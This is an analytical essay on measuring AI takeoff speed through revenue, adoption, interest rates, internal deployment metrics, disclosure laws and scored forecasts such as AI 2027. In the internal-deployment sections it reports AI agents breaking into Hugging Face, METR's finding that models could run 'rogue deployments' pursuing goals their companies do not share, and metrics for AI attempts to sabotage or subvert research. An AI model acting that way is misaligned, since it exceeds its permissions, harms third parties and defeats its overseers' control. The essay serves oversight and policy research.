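The accounting differences hardly affect these dates. Starting from $150 billion instead of $131 billion makes them less than two months earlier at threefold growth and less than one month earlier at tenfold. The growth rate matters far more, and tenfold growth for another two years looks unlikely. Customers would then be spending the equivalent of about 8.5% of today's world output on AI, which they could afford only by cutting other spending heavily or becoming much richer. Anthropic's prospectus cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and describes that figure as probably too low. The forecast averages around $4 trillion a year over five or six years, and it covers AI's effect on the whole economy rather than what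 AI companies earn.

Contracts for computing power give an earlier indication of growth than sales do, because companies sign them in advance. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September. Computing power cost it 48% of sales in the second quarter. If all the committed money buys computing power and that ratio holds, it would support about $147 billion of revenue over the year, which would require the run rate to grow about 3.7-fold. Revenue could be higher, because Anthropic can rent more chips at short notice and more efficient models would bring in more revenue per chip. But the company does not appear to have contracted for enough computing power to support another year of tenfold growth.

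If AI companies' revenue grows threefold to tenfold a year, it will be between $1.2 trillion and $13 trillion by late 2028. If AI fully automates its own research around then, as some forecasters expect, revenue could be well short of the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano's slow takeoff requires. His test would then favour fast takeoff, even though no industry has ever earned so much so quickly.

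### Why revenue rises and falls for other reasons

A company's revenue from AI is its price multiplied by usage, and neither depends only on how capable the AI is. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter. If a company halves its prices and its revenue grows by 50%, usage has tripled, so revenue growth understates the spread of AI. In a price war, revenue could fall while both usage and capability rise.

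Supply also limits revenue. Anthropic has struggled to get enough computing power and has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips. When customers are waiting for capacity, a new data centre raises revenue even if the models don't improve.

Customers also switch between companies. A few weeks before Anthropic's listing, daily use of OpenAI's Codex was ten times what it had been in early August, partly because it drew users from Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue then stalled in October and November. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links this to a poorly received model and to competition, with Google's new Neon model gaining users. A plateau at one company is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has stalled. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together cancels out some of the switching between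 them, but the total still misses customers who move to Google or to models they can run themselves.

Revenue figures leave out AI that companies build for their own use. Meta and Microsoft spent billions on Anthropic's models and have since pushed their staff towards in-house tools. The work may be just as automated as before, but no sale takes place when staff use those tools. Christiano foresaw this problem and suggested that spending on AI might be a more robust measure than revenue, especially if big technology companies mostly use their AI themselves.

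Revenue can also overstate how far AI has spread beyond the technology industry. Five customers provided roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), an average of about $1.6 billion each. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

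### Revenue as an anchor for capability

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as an anchor for its forecasts, on the rough rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The attraction is that customers pay for useful work, while a benchmark score may reflect training aimed at the benchmark. In symbols,

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = 10^(Δ*ECI* / 15)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are revenue at two dates and Δ*ECI* is the gain in capability between them. Since the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, the rule implies tenfold growth every year.

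Revenue in 2026 gives a rough test of the rule relating revenue to capability. The best ECI score should have risen by about 12 points in ten months, which predicts 6.3-fold growth in revenue. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.5-fold, from $29 billion to $131 billion, which corresponds to a rise of about 10 points and is reasonably close to the prediction. But the rule works badly for each company alone. Anthropic's ninefold growth would correspond to 14 points of progress and OpenAI's 2.5-fold growth to 6, when much of the difference probably comes from customers choosing one company over the other.

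The more basic weakness is that any two quantities that grow steadily will appear to follow a rule like this. The relationship comes from a few years when AI companies started with almost no revenue and could multiply it without running out of customers. As their revenue becomes a noticeable share of the economy, each extra 15 points should multiply it by less.

A fast takeoff would break the rule. If a company's internal models gained 45 points in six months, its revenue would have to grow a thousandfold to keep up, from $50 billion to $50 trillion. No company could find enough customers or chips to do that, so anyone who inferred capability from revenue would badly underestimate it. Revenue is a useful check on whether benchmark gains are real during steady growth, but low revenue does not show that capability is still low.

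### How widely firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share that do had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both figures come from the same question, so a change in wording doesn't explain the rise. The Bureau used to ask only about AI in the production of goods and services, and got a higher figure when it began asking about any business function.

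Adoption is growing much more slowly than revenue. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, while the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth over a similar period. Most of the extra revenue must therefore come from firms that already used AI and now spend far more. Consistent with this, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in revenue over the past year, and 11,900 brought in at least $100,000 each.

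The survey measures the share of firms that use AI, but not how much each firm uses it. A café whose owner drafts a menu with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated half of its software testing. Once most firms have tried AI, the share will level off, even if AI later takes over most of their work.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring how deeply companies use AI. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all companies surveyed reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, the same share as the year before. The effect could still have grown at companies that already had one, and competition may lead companies to pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. Even so, a slow takeoff has large economic effects before its fastest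 phase, and these figures suggest that such effects have barely begun.

Slow adoption elsewhere does not mean AI is progressing slowly at the companies that make it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast over the year to October as before, while the Census figure rose by a few points. Other firms take much longer than AI companies to put a new model to use, so slow adoption is expected at this stage in either a fast or a slow takeoff and barely changes their relative odds. It would become informative if AI research were close to full automation and most other firms were still reporting no effect on earnings.

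### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching takeoff in ordinary economic statistics. He defines the singularity as a point after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, this can happen only if information technology can substitute well enough for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. As computing gets cheaper, firms then use so much more of it that spending on it takes up a growing share of the economy.

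The model's predictions can be checked against national accounts. As the singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up, owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income, and the stock of capital should grow relative to output. Information technology should also make up a growing share of that capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests failed, and productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, but so slowly that the singularity would be on the order of a century away if those trends continued.

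Nordhaus's data end before the current wave of AI, and the industry is still too small to change his main results. Even if all of the $131 billion went to owners of capital, it would raise capital's share of world income by only about 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, which makes it look a little more like the economy in his model, but one company selling a scarce product is poor evidence about the whole economy.

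The tests are much better at confirming a slow takeoff than at warning of a fast one. In a slow takeoff, capital's share and productivity growth should rise for several years before the fastest phase, so statistical offices would have time to report it. A fast takeoff that began inside a few AI companies could be over before it appeared in annual accounts. Failed tests are therefore evidence that a slow takeoff is not well under way, but they are hardly any evidence against a fast one starting next year.

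### Real interest rates

Financial markets could react sooner, because investors trade on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. A standard equation gives the reasoning:

*i* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *i* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of people's consumption. The term *ρ* combines impatience with the yearly chance of dying, and *θ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30%, the rate rises to 31%, because they have little reason to save when they will be rich anyway. Expecting a catastrophe also raises the rate, because people who don't expect to survive have no reason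 to save. The test therefore works whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real rates. Rates were low when they first published the argument in early 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In models that link interest rates to expected growth, this means investors lowered their growth expectations or gave less weight to extreme outcomes, good and bad.

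Low interest rates can show that investors don't confidently expect a takeoff, but not that they give it no chance. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of a takeoff that would make a 30-year bond almost worthless to its owner, because the owner would be either very rich or dead. The bond's price should fall by about 10%, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. Government borrowing and central banks' decisions can easily move rates by that much. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. AI companies' borrowing for data centres could also push rates up without anyone expecting explosive growth.

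Yields on shorter bonds would rise more if investors thought a takeoff was close. If the same 10% chance applied within five years, the yield on a five-year bond would rise by about 2.1 points. But this shows when investors expect extreme growth, not how suddenly they think it will begin.

Share prices suggest that investors expect AI to be very profitable but don't expect a takeoff soon. Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and by early December they were trading 45% higher, which valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion. If AI revenue reached $10 trillion a year and Anthropic took half of it with a 10% profit margin, it would earn $500 billion a year, and investors would recover its whole value in less than five years. They would probably pay far more if they were confident of that outcome within two years. But they may expect competition or taxes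 to take most of the profit, so even a low share price would be weak evidence about the technology.

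## Internal deployment, and who outside the companies can see it

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before or without public release. If a company keeps its best system for its own research, it earns no revenue from that system, and outsiders can't run benchmarks on it. Companies automate their research with these systems, so the earliest signs of a takeoff should appear in records that only the companies hold.

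### What companies use before the public does

AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

A six-week delay hides more from outsiders when progress is faster. If time horizons double every four months, the best internal model will have a horizon about 1.3 times as long as the best public one, a gap too small for METR's tests to measure reliably. If horizons doubled every month, the internal model's would be about 2.6 times as long. Public benchmarks would therefore lag furthest behind internal capabilities during a fast takeoff, when governments would most need them.

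Some models are never released to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. People who track only released models don't see what such a system can do, and learn of its contribution to research only through later models. Unreleased models can also change how analysts read a trend. At Anthropic, the scores of public models had suggested a one-time jump, but those of unreleased models pointed to a lasting speed-up.

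Even a released model may be more useful to the company that made it than to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff may use versions without the usual safeguards, connect them to the company's code and let them start training runs or direct other AI systems. A company can also keep training a model on its own code and split it into several variants without creating a new version for outsiders to test. Access to the company's code and computing power probably speeds up research more than the missing safeguards do. Benchmark scores don't capture that advantage because benchmarks test the model without this access.

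### What outside evaluators have learned

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta worked with METR to examine how they deploy unreleased models internally. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls this the first systematic study of the subject by outside experts. METR concluded that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to operate small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals that the company might not share. The finding concerns companies' control over their models, and it would be worrying before either a fast or a slow takeoff.

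The companies described their own AI use in broad terms. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement to METR that it used AI "in practically all parts of the company", including agents that help train and evaluate future models. Google reported using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither statement gives an amount, so a company could have written either one whether AI had doubled its pace of research or increased it by a tenth.

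The study was part of a longer plan. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed regularly assessing each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, then combining the results into a public assessment of the industry. That approach suits internal deployment, because a review tied to a model's release can't cover a model used only inside the company. But METR relies partly on information it requests from the companies. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked the findings could withdraw both.

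When a model stays internal, evaluators also lose the evidence they could get from outside users. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not contain enough evidence to support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research in a key domain. Many people outside Anthropic were using Opus 4.6 by then, so the lack of such reports was some evidence that it could not.

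Anthropic has also said that it runs about 30,000 agents at once and uses 6% of its research computing for safety. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so Anthropic's agents probably outnumber its research staff several times over. However, the number of agents is a poor measure of how much research they do. If a researcher runs ten agents on a problem instead of one and keeps the best answer, the count rises tenfold, but the useful output may barely change.

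The 6% figure is more useful for judging how safe a takeoff would be than for detecting one. If Anthropic's research computing tripled and the share stayed the same, its safety researchers would also have three times as much computing. That might not be enough if the new systems were much harder to check, and the share doesn't measure that difficulty.

### How late the news arrives

An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how long news from inside a company can take to reach the people who need it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

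The other incident took far longer to reach a government. It involved access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later. In Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, the third doubling of software efficiency takes only 2.6 months, so a government that heard about internal research 84 days late would be reacting to systems at least one doubling out of date.

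News of faster research could easily take even longer to get out than news of a break-in, which has a victim who may notice and complain. Outsiders would see no sign of faster research until the company released a better model.

### The GovAI list of fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which comes mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes fourteen metrics that companies could track. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. Only the tests of research ability count as leading indicators of automation. The other timing entries below are based on what each metric counts, and a dash marks metrics that are mainly about human oversight of AI.

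| Group | Metric | Timing | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Possible outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks | Leads | High | Low | Independent testers |
| Experiments | Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Leads | Moderate | Low to moderate | Independent testers |
| Experiments | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | – | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | None named |
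| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | – | High | Low to moderate | Independent testers |
| Experiments | Gains in computing efficiency | Lags | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Researchers with public data |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Lags | High | Low | Survey designers |
| Surveys | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Lags | Low to moderate | High | Governments, survey designers |
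| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Lags | Moderate | Low to moderate | Makers of tracking software |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | – | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | None named |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | – | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Governments |
| Organisation | Researcher headcount and performance | Lags | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Researchers with public data |
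| Organisation | Distribution of computing power | Lags | Moderate to high | High | Governments, researchers with public data |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | Lags | High | Moderate | Governments |
| Organisation | What AI may do without approval | May lead slightly | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | None named |

Companies already publish many of the metrics that are easy to collect and harmless to disclose, such as benchmark scores, but these mostly measure what AI could do. Metrics of how a company uses AI tend to be more sensitive, and outsiders can estimate only a few of them. The capital share is an unusually good compromise, because accountants already have the data and the figure reveals little about a company's methods.

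Permission lists may give slightly earlier warning than the other organisational metrics, since a company has to let agents launch large training runs before they can do so routinely. But practice may differ from the formal rules, as staff might grant exceptions easily or approve agents' requests without reading them.

Several of the metrics are much more useful together. If AI's role in important decisions grows while defects in its work become more common, the company is relying more on systems it checks less well. Either change alone would have less worrying explanations.

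#### The distribution of computing power

A company can divide its computing power among training, experiments, evaluation, customers and the agents its own staff use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing the growth in computing power for these internal agents with the growth in computing power for customers. This separates automation from ordinary growth. Suppose a company uses 10 units for internal agents and 100 for customers. If both triple, the ratio stays at 10%, and the company has only grown. If internal use rises to 90 units and customer use to 300, the ratio rises to 30%, which suggests that AI is doing more of the research.

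The ratio can also move for unrelated reasons. A price cut might double customer use and halve the ratio without any change in the research teams. The ratio could also stay flat while automation increased, if more efficient models let agents do twice the work on the same chips. It is most informative when chips are scarce and customers are waiting. A company that then moves computing power from customers to its own agents gives up revenue, which it is unlikely to do unless the agents are valuable. We would also expect this shift in a fast takeoff.

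Companies track their computing use closely for planning and costs, so the main work would be sorting it into agreed categories. A program could label each job as it enters the cluster. But the results would show rivals how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing even the computing power used for their main training runs. Outside estimates based on spending can show roughly how companies divide their computing power, but not the detail that matters here.

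#### The capital share

The capital share is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on all other research costs has a capital share of 80%. The share should rise as AI replaces paid staff.

If the company spends another $10 billion on a larger training run, its capital share rises to 90% without any automation. If instead chip prices fall by half, the original $8 billion of computing costs $4 billion, and the share drops to 67% even though the company does the same work. An analyst therefore has to know how the company uses its computing power before drawing conclusions from the share.

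The percentage also becomes harder to read near the top of its range. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small, but computing costs have gone from nine times all other spending to 19 times. That ratio shows the change more clearly. Neither figure is much evidence of takeoff speed by itself, because a slow takeoff would also raise both.

#### Researcher headcount

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that as AI takes over researchers' work, companies' research headcount could stay high or even rise before any decline, because people become more valuable while AI still needs them for some tasks.

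Suppose a research project has ten equally long tasks and AI takes over eight. A researcher who does only the other two can now support five projects instead of one. If the company has enough ideas and computing power for more projects, each new researcher adds more than before, so the company should hire. If AI then learns the last two tasks, an extra researcher adds little and hiring stops. Headcount would rise through most of the automation and fall only after it was complete.

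Rising headcount therefore doesn't show that AI research is being automated slowly. How long the rise lasts is more informative, because a slow takeoff requires some tasks to keep needing humans for years. The mix of staff could give an earlier sign than the total. CSET suggests watching for companies that lay off junior research engineers while hiring more research scientists, which would show which work they expect AI to take over next. Outsiders can follow some of this through LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. But hiring also depends on funding and the job market, and in a fast takeoff AI could take over staff's work before the company changed its hiring.

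The ten-task example also shows a weakness that many of the metrics share. Automating the last two tasks might speed up research far more than automating the first eight did, even though it would increase AI's share of the work by less. Nearly all the GovAI metrics could look stable just before the most important change.

### How CSET's indicators differ

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* has a similar list, from an expert workshop in July 2025. It marks which indicators seemed especially easy to collect and which seemed especially valuable. Three got both marks: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. METR, Epoch AI and the companies have all since published measurements of this kind.

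CSET and GovAI disagree about measures of spending and staffing. CSET gives neither mark to the distribution of research spending or to employment patterns. GovAI calls computing distribution, capital share and headcount relatively straightforward to track, and wants governments to collect the first two confidentially. GovAI is more convincing on ease, since companies already keep these records, but CSET's caution about the measures' value is also fair, because many other things can affect them.

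CSET lists the gap between internal and public models as an indicator and marks it as easy to collect. GovAI's fourteen metrics don't include it. Companies should report that gap in capability as well as in months. CSET also suggests estimating the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. That would count contributions instead of lines of code, though researchers might disagree about who deserved the credit. GovAI pays much more attention than CSET does to whether people can still oversee the research.

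CSET also arranges research tasks on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. Participants in its workshop knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Data on strategy may become available only shortly before full automation, so CSET suggests measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. If each rung took much less time than the last, that would be evidence for a fast takeoff. However, there are only four rungs and no sharp lines between them, so an analyst would have very few data points.

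Workshop participants doubted that any data could go far toward settling the dispute. People who expect fast progress can attribute an AI's failure at a task to temporary problems with its tools, while those who expect slow progress can say that a newly automated task was unusually easy to automate. Both groups can therefore keep their forecasts despite a good deal of contrary evidence. Better indicators would help most if each side said beforehand which readings would change its mind.

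### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use almost identically. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send regulators confidential summaries of these assessments every quarter. The European Union's code of practice applies to companies that sign it and explains how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of the texts in January 2026, before New York finalised its law. Their analysis does not cover Illinois' SB 315.

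| Rules | Disclosure about internal use | Reports of serious incidents | What regulators lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and confidential quarterly summaries | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A register of developers and a way to verify the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus registration with the state every two years | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | A list of internal systems, a way to verify the summaries, and whistleblower protections |
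| EU code of practice | High-level safety framework, with detailed reports on models placed on the market | Throughout the life of a model | Detailed results for purely internal models |

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses that these rules share. One is that it is unclear when the duties begin. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A model can go gradually from an experiment to something the whole company relies on, with no single day on which its deployment began.

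The European rules are unclear about which internal models they cover. Kwon and Casper argue that most should fall under the AI Act once a company builds them into a system for its own use, because the Act then treats them as placed on the market. Under that reading, which nobody has tested, the Act should also require the detailed report, yet they expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework for such models. CSET adds that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only outside the EU.

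The next weakness is timing. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it need not update its disclosures before the next quarterly summary. Quarterly reports are frequent by the standards of regulation, but in a fast takeoff, software could double in efficiency between two of them.

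Finally, regulators can't check what they receive. Both state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the models themselves. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment would apply only when a model left the company. A developer could use a powerful model internally for years without anyone enforcing the rules.

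For judging takeoff speed, the content of the reports is a bigger problem than their frequency. The state laws cover catastrophic risk, not how much research AI does or how fast AI is progressing. A company could meet every deadline without reporting any of the figures on the GovAI or CSET lists.

Kwon and Casper suggest several ways to close the gaps. One is to apply rules once a model does important work that the company relies on, whatever the company calls it. This would target the right systems, but regulators would again depend on the company's description. Another is to require an assessment before a company uses more than a set amount of total computing power to run a model internally. This would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless systems and miss efficient, dangerous ones. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a standard report that would satisfy all three sets of rules.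 Companies would file a new one whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. That would cut duplicate paperwork and tie reports to real changes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can look at its records directly and ask staff what they mean. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. All these commitments are voluntary.

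Such access let METR separate the effect of AI from that of larger training runs in its investigation at Anthropic. OpenAI has had outside investigators too, but METR and Redwood Research's brief inquiry in August examined how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, not how fast the company's research was moving.

An embedded evaluator who can choose which records to examine is much harder to mislead than one who sees only what the company selects. The right to publish matters just as much, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years, and need its permission to stay, may also become reluctant to criticise it.

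Chan and colleagues propose giving such access a legal basis. Governments could require independent evaluators to test models before internal deployment, or place evaluators inside certain companies to audit or supervise research. They compare this with the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants and with the federal supervision of banks. The strictest rules would apply to companies at the frontier of automated research, or to those whose systems pass some threshold of research ability. That threshold would be hard to set, partly because companies run many of the tests that would show whether they had crossed it.

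The proposed reports would also cover other information that a takeoff forecast needs: possible bottlenecks such as computing power and long training runs, the share of research contributions from AI, and how quickly algorithms improve. Companies would also explain how they decide to give internal systems wider use. The proposal has some weight because its authors include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their support does not commit their employers, though, and large companies can handle reporting duties that might burden smaller rivals.

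### Confidential reports or publication

The case for confidentiality is strongest for the most useful data. A detailed account of how a company divides its computing power, or of which research tasks its agents do well, could help competitors go faster. Requiring companies to publish it might therefore speed up the AI development that governments want to monitor. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in other high-risk industries already check company data without making it public. To do this for AI, a government would need secure facilities and staff who can interpret the data.

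Publishing a report lets many more people check it for mistakes. Outside researchers, for instance, could question Anthropic's conversion from productivity to progress only because the company published it. A confidential report may go to an office with a few experts, and the public can't tell whether they understood it or acted on it.

GovAI suggests that governments could collect sensitive metrics as industry-wide totals or averages to protect individual companies. But an average can hide a company that might be entering a fast takeoff. If AI has made progress 1.2 times as fast at four companies and three times as fast at a fifth, the average is 1.56, which looks like moderate progress everywhere. Publishing the highest figure as well would help, although with so few companies, readers could probably guess whose it was.

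CSET describes a two-level system in which governments receive the details and the public gets a more general report. This seems the most workable arrangement, as long as the public version includes a few comparable numbers. Some participants with government experience at CSET's workshop praised companies' willingness to share information informally. CSET warns that strict legal duties could make companies more careful about what they share, for example by giving their legal teams more say. Legal requirements may also go out of date as researchers learn which indicators matter. But informal sharing is voluntary, and a company is least likely to share information when it has something to hide.

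### Reasons to overstate or understate

Companies want to look advanced to investors but unthreatening to regulators, so the direction of the bias in what they report depends on the metric. They have reason to advertise high benchmark scores and omit poor ones, but to play down AI's role in major decisions or its attempts to subvert research. Researchers may also understate how much AI contributed to a decision, to protect their own reputations.

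A company's incentives affect how much its report is worth as evidence. Suppose a company that wants to impress investors would announce a high level of automation 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. If strict rules applied to highly automated companies, the company might instead announce it 50% of the time if true and 5% if false. The announcement would be rarer, but ten times as likely if true as if false. Silence would also be less reassuring, because 50% of highly automated companies would say nothing, compared with 10% in the first case.

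Companies also have little reason to be the first to disclose how much AI speeds up their research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, call this speed-up the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They expect individual companies to hesitate to measure and share it, because competitors and regulators might use the results against them. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with a government's help, and warn that outsiders' guesses would be far less reliable.

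Common measurements would need careful definitions. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway to that threshold if only the 26% of work that Claude leads is counted, but it passed the threshold months ago if the work Claude does under close direction is included. A company that could choose the definition after seeing the result could report whichever answer suited it.

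## Scoring events against scenarios and forecasts written in advance

Forecasters who interpret results only after seeing them can fit very different results to the same view. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can call a big improvement in a new model the start of one and, if the next model barely improves, call that a lull. Hindsight also makes it hard to reconstruct how probable each result seemed beforehand. Writing predictions down in advance removes much of the problem.

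A sceptic who was looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 wrote the forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027* after realising that the gloating wouldn't count without a public prediction. One prediction is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument, because METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, although people still run the research.

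Precise predictions are much easier to score. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of named people's forecasts, rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, and this clearly didn't happen.

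Intermediate predictions also help, because a forecast with only a final date can't be scored until that date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues on these grounds that Anthropic deserves some credit for its forecast but should have defined its terms better and predicted some earlier steps.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The most detailed set of dated predictions is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It describes, a few months at a time, how a fictional leading company automates coding and then the rest of AI research. The takeoff is fast, with full automation of coding leading to superintelligence within 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

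In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but detailed ones give people something specific to examine. If a scenario makes 20 independent predictions, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is only about 1%. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far events have departed from a scenario than whether it came true.

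The table compares some of its measurable claims with later results. SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software bugs.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
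| Leading company's run rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | At least $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon for coding, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | About 3 hours in May 2026 |

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable claims had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the qualitative claims were on schedule.

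A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months, which is a pace of roughly a third. For a benchmark, an analyst can instead compare the actual gain with the predicted one. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise by 13 points, and it rose by 2.5, or 19% of the predicted gain.

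The authors made a forecast by applying the overall pace to the rest of the scenario, in which the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation stretches the takeoff itself from 12 months to 18, as if the speed of events before a takeoff determined the speed of the takeoff. The two could easily differ, because revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 mostly depended on trends already under way, while the length of a takeoff depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Many people who expect a slow takeoff would also have predicted rapid growth in 2025, so the 65% is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed.

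### Measures ahead of and behind the scenario

The overall percentage depends heavily on how the authors combined the measures. Taken individually, their 15 predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power. The authors preferred to average by category so that no one topic would dominate, which gave 58% to 66%. That is reasonable, but the choice of method changes the result by about as much as a year of new events might.

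The same measure could score very differently depending on which version of the forecast it was compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' original forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

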